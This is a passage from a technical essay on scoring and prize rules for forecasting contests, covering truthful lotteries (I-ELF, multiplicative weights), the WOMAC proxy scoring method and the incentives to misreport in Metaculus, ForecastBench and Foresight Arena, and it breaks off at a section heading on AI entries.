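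This condition can fail even when the events are independent. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) considers a contestant that expects its rival's success on the first event to predict its success on the later ones. Suppose the rival reports 0.9 on the first event, and the contestant thinks the rival will be unbeatable if the event happens and hopeless if it doesn't. The contestant's first report can then affect the result only if the event doesn't happen, so it does best to report a probability near 0 even if it believes the probability is 0.8. Few contestants would hold such extreme views, but many will be unsure how good their rivals are, which is enough to violate the condition.

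### An approximately truthful lottery

I-ELF adds a lot of luck. Suppose one contestant out of 100 is always perfectly right and the other 99 are always completely wrong. Each event's lottery awards one point, which the perfect contestant wins with probability 2% and each of the others with probability almost 1%. After 100 events, the perfect contestant will have about two points on average, but the luckiest of the other 99 will probably have at least four. A contest that chose the contestant with the highest score would have identified the perfect contestant after one event.

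Frongillo and colleagues prove that I-ELF needs at least about (n/4) ln n events when the number of contestants is large. The same is true of any contest that gives one point per event by a truthful lottery, provided that it treats contestants alike and that no contestant can raise both its own chance and a rival's. They therefore settle for approximate truthfulness, using a standard machine-learning algorithm called multiplicative weights as a contest. The principal adds up each contestant's quadratic scores over all the events and picks contestant i with probability

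exp(η × total score of i) / (sum of exp(η × total score) over all contestants)

The principal chooses a parameter η that controls how strongly the lottery favours high scores. If η is 0, every contestant has the same chance of winning. As η grows, the mechanism approaches a contest in which the highest score wins. With η at 0.01, a contestant that leads a rival by 100 points is about 2.7 times as likely to win as that rival.

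When η is small, the mechanism is approximately truthful because one event can change the total score by at most 1, and over such a short range the exponential curve is almost a straight line. The denominator also hardly changes. A contestant's chance of winning therefore rises almost in proportion to its score on the event, and it does best to report close to its belief. Frongillo and colleagues show that this holds whatever the outcomes of the other events, so it also holds for a contestant that doesn't yet know them. If η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the belief is dominated. With η at 0.0125, for example, every undominated report is within 0.05 of the belief.

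The actual distortion can be much smaller than this bound. When η is 0.2, the bound allows a report to differ from the contestant's belief by up to 0.8. But in a large field where all the rivals report 0.5, a contestant who believes the probability is 0.8 does best to report about 0.82.

The proof assumes that contestants believe the events are independent and treat their rivals' reports as fixed and uninformative. Correlation between events can break the guarantee. If 100 questions all resolve the same way, they act like a single question with η multiplied by 100. With η at 0.0125 and many rivals reporting 0.5, a contestant with a belief of 0.6 should report about 0.72 on every question. That is about 0.12 from the contestant's belief, well over the guaranteed limit of 0.05. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the definitions of accuracy and of the number of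 events needed to events whose outcomes depend on one another.

### How many events each contest needs

Each of these contests has a proved bound on how many events are enough to pick, with probability 1 − δ, a contestant whose accuracy is within ε of the best. The table gives the bounds for 100 contestants, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Contest | Events sufficient, by formula | Number | How contestants report |
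|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 2 ln(n/δ) / ε² | about 1,500 | Honestly, by assumption |
| I-ELF | 5(n − 1) ln(4(n − 1)/δ) / ε² | about 444,000 | Honestly, under belief independence |
| Multiplicative weights, η = ε/40 | 200 ln(2n/δ) / ε² | about 166,000 | Within 0.01 of their beliefs |

All three formulas come from Frongillo and colleagues. Their I-ELF theorem states a bound of 444,000 events, but the constants in the printed proof support only a weaker bound of about 1.5 million. Both are far below the original bound of about 16 million from Witkowski and colleagues.

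These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, so they don't show that multiplicative weights needs 100 times as many events as an honest highest-score-wins contest. A rough calculation is more informative. Suppose the best contestant's average score is 0.1 above that of 99 equally good rivals. Under multiplicative weights, its chance of winning after m events is about

1 / (1 + 99 × exp(−0.1 × η × m))

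This reaches 95% after about 30,000 events with η at 0.0025, as in the table, and after about 6,000 with η at 0.0125. For I-ELF, approximating the points by a bell curve gives nearly 200,000 events. I-ELF's large number therefore comes mostly from the lottery itself rather than from a loose proof.

For comparison, Frongillo and colleagues note that Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 contestants and the equivalent of only 2,278 yes-or-no events. By the same formulas, with the same ε and δ, that is enough events for the highest-score-wins guarantee, which assumes honest reports, but far too few for either lottery's guarantee.

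They also prove that the number of events any contest needs, even one with direct access to the contestants' beliefs, grows at least in proportion to ln(n)/ε². Multiplicative weights matches this growth rate, so they conclude that strategic behaviour does not increase the number of events needed. This is true of the growth rate but leaves out the constant, which is 200 in the bound for multiplicative weights and 2 in the bound for honest contestants.

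The ranking of the two lotteries also depends on the number of contestants. The I-ELF bound grows roughly in proportion to that number, while the bound for multiplicative weights grows only with its logarithm. With four contestants, I-ELF's stated bound is about 8,200 events, compared with about 101,000 for multiplicative weights. Even with the weaker constants from its proof, I-ELF's bound is only about 26,000.

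The shipping company has only 200 questions. If its best candidate again scores 0.05 above each of the others, I-ELF picks that candidate a little under 40% of the time, and multiplicative weights with η at 0.0125 picks it 27% of the time. If the candidates reported honestly, choosing the one with the highest score would usually find the best. The company could raise η to favour the best candidate more strongly, but that would weaken the guarantee of near-honest reports. Frongillo and colleagues give a reason to lower η instead. A smaller η leaves contestants less to gain from modelling their rivals, which may waste effort they could spend improving their forecasts.

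### Choosing an adviser repeatedly

A principal may also need to choose repeatedly. Suppose the shipping company consults one of its four candidates each day, sees whether the port closes, and then chooses again. Each candidate wants to be chosen as often as possible. Komiyama and colleagues trace the problem to a 2017 paper by Roughgarden and Schrijvers, in which each adviser tries to maximise the raw weight that the selection algorithm gives it. Freeman and colleagues (2020) studied advisers who want to maximise their probability of selection, and gave truthful algorithms with good performance guarantees for myopic advisers, who care only about the next choice. An adviser hoping for a contract at the end of the year isn't myopic, and might accept a lower chance of selection tomorrow to improve its chance in December.

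The usual measure of performance is regret, the total score the best adviser's beliefs would have earned minus the total score of the reports the principal used. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Measuring regret against beliefs matters because an algorithm could do well compared with the advisers' reports even if every adviser misreported.

Frongillo and colleagues show that multiplicative weights is no-regret even when advisers plan ahead. After T rounds with n advisers, and with η set to √(ln n / 10T), the regret is at most

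2 × √(10 × T × ln n)

They assume that advisers avoid dominated strategies, care at least a little about some future selection, and hold beliefs that don't change over time or in response to what other advisers believe or do. For four advisers and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 745 points, or 0.07 per round. For 1,000 rounds it is 0.24 per round, which is too large to be of much use to a company that makes one choice a day.

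Komiyama and colleagues adapt I-ELF to achieve exact truthfulness for advisers who plan ahead. Before each choice, their algorithm runs a fresh lottery for every past round. Each lottery picks one adviser at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of its loss in that round. The loss is a bounded score on which lower is better. The algorithm then chooses the adviser with the fewest penalty points. The proof of truthfulness relies on redrawing the old penalties every time.

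Penalty points work better than prizes here because they make the leader more stable. The leading adviser can lose its place only if the newest round's lottery picks it, which happens with probability 1/n. This holds for a version of the algorithm that keeps its old draws. The researchers use that version to calculate the regret because it has the same expected regret as the real algorithm.

The regret grows as √(Tn) × log T, compared with √(T ln n) when advisers are honest anyway. It is higher because each lottery uses only one adviser's score. Giving every adviser its own independent draw would use more information, but Komiyama and colleagues prove that this would break truthfulness even with two advisers and two rounds. They conjecture that every truthful algorithm has regret of at least order √(Tn). Their result requires belief independence, which is hard to justify for advisers who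 learn about one another's abilities over hundreds of rounds.

Sometimes the principal sees only the chosen adviser's report, for example because it pays for each forecast. In that case, Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm sets aside some rounds for choosing an adviser at random, and learns only from those rounds. Its regret grows faster, roughly as T^(2/3) × n^(1/3), but the algorithm is the first no-regret one in this setting for advisers who plan ahead.

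### The objection to random winners

Srinivasan and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has used either ELF or the approximately truthful lotteries in a meaningful competition. They say that organisers still strongly prefer contests where the highest score wins, and that an important reason is the randomness of the alternatives. This is their impression, not a survey result, but the reluctance is understandable. A contestant who plainly had the best record and then lost a draw would feel cheated, and strong forecasters might not enter at all.

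One reply is that existing contests are already partly lotteries, as the low odds that Andrew Landgraf gave himself a year after winning Kaggle's basketball contest suggest. But the amount of luck also matters. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that ELF and multiplicative weights work because they add more noise than the outcomes do, so a contestant gains little by making its own score more variable. An organiser who adopts them therefore accepts more luck, and the calculations above suggest much more in a contest of ordinary size.

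As a compromise, Monroe and colleagues suggest that the organiser drop the low scorers and run a multiplicative-weights lottery among the rest, with a higher η than Frongillo and colleagues recommend. This would avoid the most embarrassing results, in which a poor forecaster wins by luck in the draw alone. They don't prove that this mechanism is approximately truthful. It would also give contestants near the cut-off a new reason to gamble, because a small change in score could eliminate them.

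Randomness is less of a problem for a principal that chooses repeatedly, since no single draw matters much. The principal can also avoid the draw if it can divide the reward or, as in training, use the relative score directly as the reward. The shipping company could, for example, give each candidate a share of its forecasting work equal to that candidate's chance of winning under ELF. A candidate that wants as much work as possible would have the same incentive to be honest as in the lottery. But if the best candidate were 0.05 ahead of the others, the three weaker ones would still do almost three quarters of the forecasting.

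## Scoring contestants against a pooled estimate of the true probability

Lotteries encourage honest reports by choosing the winner partly at random. Srinivasan and colleagues instead try to remove luck with a contest called WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd), which has no random draw and compares each report with an estimate of the event's true probability. They use "true probability" to mean the best forecast anyone could make from all the available information.

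### Noise in the outcomes

An outcome is either 0 or 1, while its probability usually lies in between, so the outcome is a very noisy measure of that probability. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens. A forecaster who reported 0.06 was almost exactly right but gets a squared error of 0.88, while one who reported 0.5 gets only 0.25.

This kind of luck averages out over many questions, but slowly. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.3, and one contestant always reports 0.3 while another always reports 0.4. The better contestant gains an average of 0.01 points per question over the other, but chance typically moves the gap by about 0.09 points per question. After 100 questions, the weaker contestant has about a 14% chance of being ahead. If the principal could score the reports against the true probability of 0.3, one question would be enough to identify the better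 contestant.

Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the same noise rewards contestants for distorting their predictions. In their example, contestants' honest predictions of a quantity are all close to zero, but the outcome will probably be far above or below zero, so whoever made the highest or lowest prediction nearly always wins. If ten equally skilled contestants are all honest, each wins 10% of the time. A contestant who instead reports a number just above everyone else's wins nearly half the time. Yes-or-no questions create a similar incentive, because the outcome is always at one end of the scale.

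### Scoring against the true value

If noise is the cause, a contest that scored reports against the truth should not reward distortion. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the truth, honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium under these conditions:

- The questions are alike and independent of one another.
- Once the truth is fixed, one contestant's error gives no information about another's.
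- Errors are equally likely in every direction, and their pattern is the same wherever the truth lies. No estimate is impossible.
- Each contestant thinks the truth is most likely to be at its own estimate, and less likely the farther away it is.

The proof compares two possible reports, u and v, where u is closer to the contestant's own estimate:

1. Divide the possible truths into those closer to u and those closer to v.
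2. By symmetry, every truth on u's side has a mirror image on v's side. Reporting u improves the chance of winning in the first case by exactly as much as reporting v does in the second.
3. The contestant thinks the truth on u's side is more likely, because it is closer to its own estimate. So u gives the better overall chance of winning, and the honest estimate beats every other report.

When the target is a 0-or-1 outcome, the third step fails, because the target is never near an estimate such as 0.3.

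The theorem fits probabilities poorly, since errors can't be symmetric around a true probability of 0.02. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. But a contestant then wins most often by reporting its average log-odds, which can correspond to a different probability from its belief. For example, a contestant that thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 has a belief of 0.7, but its average log-odds correspond to 0.75.

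The symmetry condition also excludes contestants who start from a base rate and adjust, because their estimates lean towards the base rate. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that experts typically reason about the specific question instead of adjusting towards a general prior. But good forecasters often reason about the specific question and also adjust towards a prior.

### Proxy scoring rules

In practice, the principal has to estimate the true probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, had already worked out when scoring against an estimate preserves honesty. A proxy scoring rule is a scoring rule that uses an estimate t, called the proxy, in place of the outcome. The quadratic version is 1 − (r − t)², and if the report can't affect the proxy, its expected value is

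1 − (r − E[t])² − Var(t)

The report appears only in the middle term, so the contestant's best report is E[t], the value it expects the proxy to take. This matches the contestant's belief if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that the proxy's average equals the true probability, whatever that is. The outcome is an unbiased but noisy proxy, with a variance of 0.21 for an event with a probability of 0.3. A pool of forecasts can have a much lower variance, but it is usually at least slightly biased.

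The researchers tested a proxy made from the forecasts themselves on a year of data from the Good Judgment Project. They took the mean forecast m on each question and pushed it away from 0.5 with the formula m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), which turns 0.7 into about 0.84. With up to four questions, the proxy score identified the better of two forecasters slightly more often than scoring against outcomes did, but with more questions it did so less often. With 30 questions, they estimate that the proxy score picked the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for outcomes. The proxy's low variance helps most when there are few questions, but its bias remains as questions are added.

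### How WOMAC works

WOMAC uses outcomes to decide whose forecasts go into the proxy. To score one contestant on one question, the version that Srinivasan and colleagues prefer works as follows:

1. Leave out that contestant and that question.
2. Compare the other contestants' reports on the remaining questions with the outcomes, and keep the most accurate few per cent.
3. Average those peers' reports on the omitted question.
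4. Give the contestant a penalty equal to the squared distance between its report and that average.

The principal repeats this for every contestant and question, and the contestant with the lowest total penalty wins. (The printed formula for this version ranks peers on all the questions, although the general definition leaves out the one being scored. Including it would favour peers who happened to be lucky on that question.)

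Suppose the shipping company keeps the best two peers for each of its four candidates. On one question, the port closes after the candidates make these reports:

| Candidate | Average squared error on other questions | Report | Pooled estimate | WOMAC penalty | Squared error against the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.155 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.49 |
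| C | 0.160 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.200 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 0.09 |

D does far better than the others when scored against the outcome, but far worse under WOMAC, because the most accurate peers gave a closure a low probability. WOMAC's result is an improvement if D was merely lucky, but it penalises D for being right if D had information the others lacked.

Srinivasan and colleagues justify WOMAC partly with a second theorem. Under similar conditions, the best contestant is more likely to win when the estimate of the truth is less noisy. But they have not proved that WOMAC itself is truthful, and they say its complexity makes the incentives hard to analyse directly.

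A contestant can lower its expected penalty by reporting what it expects its peers to say instead of what it believes. If it believes the probability is 0.7 but expects the best peers to average 0.3, it minimises its expected penalty by reporting 0.3. Srinivasan and colleagues think contestants are unlikely to try to guess one another's reports, because only peers with good records count towards the estimate. That is reasonable if a contestant trusts those peers more than itself. Similarly, a review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), concludes that proxy scoring may work if everyone is truthful and considers the pool more accurate than their own belief. But Srinivasan and colleagues' argument is weak for a contestant with information that the best peers lack, which is often the contestant a principal most wants to hear from.

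Dishonest equilibria are also possible. If every contestant reports 0.5 on every question, they all tie whatever the outcomes. A contestant that starts reporting its beliefs is penalized, because the pooled estimates it is scored against stay at 0.5. Its reports may also enter its rivals' pools, but each pool contains at least two peers, so the rivals' pooled estimates move at most half as far as its own reports did. The rivals therefore receive smaller penalties, and it loses to all of them.

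A contestant can also affect its rivals' penalties. If A reported 0 instead of 0.2 in the example, its own penalty would rise by 0.04, but D's would rise by 0.10. This hardly matters when the pool contains dozens of peers, but the company has only four candidates.

### Tests on two forecasting contests

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on past data from two human forecasting contests. They used forecasts from the 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest. They also used 58 yes-or-no questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by a US intelligence research agency, with forecasts from the 304 people who had answered at least half of them. They filled in the missing answers with the average outcome.

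They drew random sets of 5 to 40 questions, 150 of each size, and scored every forecaster on each set with both WOMAC and the ordinary squared error against outcomes. They then measured how well each score correlated with the forecaster's squared error on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted this error better in both contests, though the gain was smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the Astral Codex Ten data, the advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, as one would expect if WOMAC mainly reduces the effect of luck.

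This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more reliably when questions are few and forecasters are many. The held-out errors are measured against real outcomes, so the test doesn't just reward agreement with the pool. But it doesn't show how WOMAC affects incentives, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody in either contest was trying to win under WOMAC. No live contest appears to have used WOMAC since.

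The average forecast of the top 5% of forecasters came closest to the outcomes, but averages over much larger shares were similarly close. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that errors across the whole crowd should be uncorrelated and so cancel out. If so, much of WOMAC's success comes from the independence of forecasters' errors, and less comes from selecting accurate peers.

### When the best peers are versions of one model

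AI contestants may not be independent. Suppose A, B and C are versions of one model, and on each of the 200 questions all three miss the true probability by 0.2 in the same direction. D uses a different model and always reports the true probability. In an ordinary contest, where the highest score wins, D would win more than 99% of the time if everyone reported honestly.

Under WOMAC, D comes last despite having the best record against the outcomes. Its two best peers are always versions of the other model, so its penalty is 0.04 per question, or 8 in total. A's best peers are D and one of A's siblings. The average of their reports is only 0.1 from A's, so A's penalty is 0.01 per question, or 2 in total. D's report enters every rival's pool but is excluded from the pool used to score D. Asking more questions widens the gap, because a shared error doesn't average out.

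The pool in this example is still much closer to the true probability than the outcome is. D's pooled estimate has a squared error of 0.04, compared with an average of 0.21 for the outcome of an event with a probability of 0.3. The theorem about less noisy estimates doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the estimate's error is unrelated to the contestants' errors.

Real models share errors to a lesser degree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in forecasting 568 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. This overstates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the errors of two forecasters who both gave the true probabilities would be perfectly correlated. If the Metaculus community's forecasts are treated as the true probabilities,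 noise in the outcomes alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.5. The rest of the correlation suggests that the models share errors, although these are old models.

Choosing the most accurate peers for the pool may increase the errors they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the leading models it tested made very similar forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 ranked third of five in accuracy, but removing it harmed the best combination of models most, because its forecasts differed from the rest. WOMAC would penalise such a contestant for the differences that make it useful and, if used as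 a training reward, would push a model to remove them.

A pool can also be less accurate than its best member. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a contest to predict the success of new ventures, every combination of evaluators tested did worse than the best single model.

Other results are more favourable to pooling. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of weaker models with the strongest model in 16 groups of AI forecasters. In 11 groups, at least one pair did as well as the strongest model or better when its weights came from earlier data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found that combining 15 models' forecasts with learned weights beat both simple averages and each individual model on 94 questions. WOMAC's general definition allows learned weights, which could give several copies of one model little more influence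 than a single copy. But Srinivasan and colleagues say that the natural way to fit them works well only when there are more questions than contestants. The shipping company meets this condition, but many contests don't. Weights also can't correct an error that all the peers share.

A principal could instead count each underlying model once, and leave out every version of a contestant's own model when scoring it. This would stop one operator from filling the pool with its own agents, which is a realistic concern, since 62 of the 173 bots in a contest Metaculus ran in early 2026 belonged to Metaculus. But in the example with 200 questions, A would be scored only against D, and D only against A's model. Both would get a penalty of 0.04 per question, and the company would need the outcomes to tell which was right.

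## How current AI forecasting contests rank and reward

Organisers of the main live contests for AI forecasters score each forecast against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, usually compare that score with rivals' scores or a market price, and rank the entrants. They use neither lotteries nor WOMAC. An entrant's gain from misreporting depends mostly on how the organiser turns scores into rank or money.

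| Contest | What a bot submits | Score | Reward | Misreport that could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bot tournament | Probabilities and distributions | Log score minus the other bots' average | Rank by total score, money by its square | Gambling, if the total is small or questions are correlated |
| Metaculus Cup | The same, updated over time | Log score minus all other entrants' average | Rank only, for bots | Gambling for a top place |
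| ForecastBench | Probabilities of yes-or-no events | Squared error, adjusted for difficulty | Rank | Gambling for a top place |
| Foresight Arena | Probabilities of yes-or-no events | Squared error, alone and compared with the market's | Public record | Gambling, or moving the market price |

### The Metaculus bot tournaments

Metaculus (2026) runs its main bot tournament three times a year, with a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions each time. It also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests, each with about 60 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* forbid human involvement in the forecasts, require bots to post their reasoning, and limit each user to one bot that can win money.

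In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Just over half were yes-or-no questions, and the rest asked for a distribution over numbers or several options. Each question stayed open for 90 minutes. Metaculus hid the bots' forecasts, so a bot could only guess what its rivals would report.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score on a question as

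100 × [ln(probability given to what happened) − average of the same logarithm for all other forecasters]

This is the relative score with a logarithmic rule, multiplied by 100, so honest reports maximise a bot's expected total. A bot that reports 0.8 when all its rivals report 0.7 gains 13.4 points if the event happens and loses 40.5 if it doesn't.

Bots rank by the sum of their Peer scores. Metaculus gives some questions less weight when their outcomes are likely to be correlated. Unless a contest's own page states otherwise, the general prize formula applies, and it gives each contestant with a positive total T a share of the pool equal to

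T² / (sum of the squares of all positive totals)

Contestants with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus also pays no prize below $50, and gives that money to higher scorers.

### What a squared prize rewards

Sylvain's 2024 announcement of the formula, *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, gives an example with a $1,000 pool. Three contestants with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48. Suppose the second contestant could exchange its certain 600 for an equal chance of 0 or 1,200, while its rivals' totals stayed the same. Its average score would still be 600, but it would win $485 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $242, which is 27% more than it would receive for the certain 600.

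When a contestant's share of the pool is small, its expected prize is proportional to the expected value of T², where T is its total score. This equals μ² + σ², where μ is the mean of T and σ is its standard deviation, so for the same mean, a contestant with more variable scores earns more money on average. The effect reverses once a contestant holds more than a quarter of the pool, because its own squared total is then a large part of the sum used to calculate its share. In spring 2026, the winning bot's total of 5,442 would have earned it less than a fifth of the pool.

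Metaculus calls its method "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions, and the figures for strong bots support this. The confidence interval for the winner's average score implies a standard deviation of about 540 points in the winner's total score. This variation added only about 1% to the bot's expected prize. Doubling it without lowering the average would have raised the expected prize by only about 3%.

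The best misreport on a single question follows from the slope of the square. An extra point is worth twice as much money to a contestant whose total is twice as high, so points matter more in whichever outcome brings the higher total. Maximising the expected square gives

odds to report = odds believed × (expected total if the event happens / expected total if it doesn't)

A bot that believes the probability is 0.8 when all its rivals report 0.7 should report 0.802 if it expects 4,000 points from the other questions. If it expects only 300, it should report about 0.845, though this raises its expected prize by only about 0.3%.

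Correlated questions make a bigger difference. Suppose one election will settle N questions, the contestant gives each side a probability of 0.5, and all its rivals report 0.5. The contestant expects B points from its other questions. If it moves all N reports by a small amount ε towards the same side, it loses about 200Nε² points on average, which lowers the expected square of its total by about 400BNε². But its total also swings up or down by about 200Nε, which adds about 40,000N²ε² to the expected square. The gamble therefore raises the expected square if 100N is greater than B. A contestant that expects 4,000 points from its other questions needs more than 40 correlated ones, while one that expects 500 needs only six. Metaculus gives correlated questions lower weights, which makes this gamble less attractive.

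The two cut-offs also encourage weak or late entrants to gamble. A bot that joins late starts at 0 points and has little to lose from a risky strategy, because a negative total is no worse than a total of zero. A bot heading for a $40 prize also has little to lose, because it will receive nothing unless its score improves.

Rank may matter more than money to a company that wants to advertise its forecaster. The top ten bots in spring 2026 averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, but their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus could not clearly separate them. With scores this close, a gamble could decide whether a bot finishes first or tenth.

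### Earlier prize formulas

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Sempere and Lawsen argued that Metaculus tournaments gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities, because only the top few places won money. They also said that the tournaments discouraged people from sharing information, and that the scoring rule of another platform, Good Judgment Open, was not proper. In an earlier forum post, they noted that the distortion is worse when there are fewer questions, and that bad incentives can matter even if nobody sets out to exploit them.

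Metaculus changed its prize formula in March 2024. The old formula was based on the exponential of a contestant's total score, and in some tournaments one person won more than 90% of the money. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, applied both formulas to past tournaments and found that the top forecaster's average share was 41% under the old formula and 21% under the new one.

The change from an exponential to a square also made honesty more attractive in long contests. If totals follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average of their exponential is exp(μ + σ²/2). Both μ and σ² grow in proportion to the number of independent questions, so while a contestant's share is small, adding questions doesn't make gambling less attractive. With the square, adding questions shrinks the benefit of variance relative to μ².

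Metaculus considered making prizes proportional to total score, so that contestants sure of a positive score would no longer gain from adding variance. It rejected the idea because everyone's share would have been very small. Bots also still have some reason to withhold information, since one bot's gain in Peer score is a loss to the others. They now have to post their reasoning, but it is hard to enforce a rule that the reasoning be useful to rivals.

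### Forecasts that stay open for weeks

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for humans, but they can't win its prizes. Its questions stay open much longer, and the Peer score averages over the whole time a question is open.

Averaging scores over time can reward misreporting if a question closes early. Suppose an event can happen only halfway through the period a question is scheduled to be open, and a forecaster gives it a probability of 0.5. If Metaculus averaged scores only until the question resolved, the early forecast would make up the whole score if the event happened, but only half of it if the event didn't. The forecaster would get the best expected score by starting at 0.67. Metaculus prevents this by including the days left after an early resolution in the average, each with a score of 0.

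### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives entrants 500 questions per round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half are "dataset" questions, generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The reward is a place on a public leaderboard, which a system can join 50 days after submission.

Not all entrants answer the same questions, so the Institute adjusts scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out the rule for market questions from the benchmark's code. It takes the squared error of the report and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. As with the relative score, the subtraction leaves honesty optimal for the average score. The leaderboard then converts the average adjusted error to an index,

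100 × (1 − √(average adjusted error + C))

where C is the market's own average squared error, 0.077 in August 2026. Because C changes as questions resolve, the index of a fixed set of forecasts can change too. The human experts' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts dated from 2024.

An entrant that cares only about rank has the usual reason to gamble, especially on dataset questions, which can each require up to eight forecasts. A developer can also submit several systems, and entries with different bets would give it a better chance of a high rank than one honest entry. In July 2026, three systems from one company, Torchcast, held the top places on the preliminary leaderboard, though nothing suggests that Torchcast was gambling.

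Entrants can see a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.93, which matches or beats 75% of leaderboard entries. The Institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. An agent that trusts the market may honestly adopt its price as its own belief, but the principal learns nothing new from a copied price.

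### Foresight Arena

Foresight Arena (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a contest run on a public blockchain, also centers on comparing agents' reports with a market price. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. An agent first submits a cryptographic code that fixes its reports without disclosing them, then reveals the reports after the deadline, so rivals can't copy them.

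The contest records the ordinary squared error and an "Alpha Score". For a market price b at the deadline, a report r and an outcome x, the Alpha Score is

(b − x)² − (r − x)²

If the price is 0.6 and an agent reports 0.8, it scores 0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't. An agent that reports the market price always scores 0.

The score is strictly proper because the market's squared error doesn't depend on r. An agent with belief p expects a score of (b − p)² − (r − p)², which is highest only when r = p. In the example, an agent that believes the probability is 0.8 and reports it expects a score of 0.2², or 0.04. The proof fails if the agent can trade on Polymarket and move b before the deadline.

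Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also calculate how many questions are needed to tell skill from luck. If the true probability is q, the variance of the Alpha Score on one question is 4q(1 − q)(b − r)². They assume that q is 0.5, that the agent's report typically differs from the price by 0.15, and that outcomes are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average advantage α, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the contest needs about 0.139/α² questions:

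| True advantage per question | Questions needed | Rounds of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

The same variance formula works for two agents if the second agent's report replaces the market price. If the true probability is always 0.3 and two contestants always report 0.3 and 0.4, detecting the difference in skill takes about 520 questions. Bold forecasts make the score noisier, contrary to a remark in the paper, but they can still make skill easier to detect. When an agent reports the true probability, its advantage grows with the square of its distance from the price, while the score's standard deviation grows only in proportion to that distance.

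The paper's leaderboard is simulated, and the real model names in it are placeholders. Three simulated forecasters with information about the true probabilities beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005 per question. After about 350 questions, none of these advantages was statistically significant.

Each agent builds a permanent public record, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say cannot be selectively reported. But anyone with an Ethereum address can register, so a developer could enter several agents under different addresses, have them bet opposite ways, and advertise only the winner.

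Prediction Arena ranks AI models by trading profit. Profit depends on the timing and size of trades as well as on beliefs, so the contest doesn't directly elicit a probability.

### AI forecasters against human experts

In *ForecastBench* (2024), expert human forecasters beat the best language model, but by late 2026 the two were nearly level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

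A gap of 20 points means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the humans did, on a geometric average. A gap of 0.26 points means about 0.3% lower. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer 2026, compared with nine in spring.

According to the spring report, Metaculus chose the bot team from results on questions the professionals didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. However, the professionals had three days per question and could see one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes.

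The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from top human forecasters on that benchmark in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the Institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

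Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 they held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that these results are more like exhibition matches than rigorous tests.

### Whether AI entries have misreported strategically

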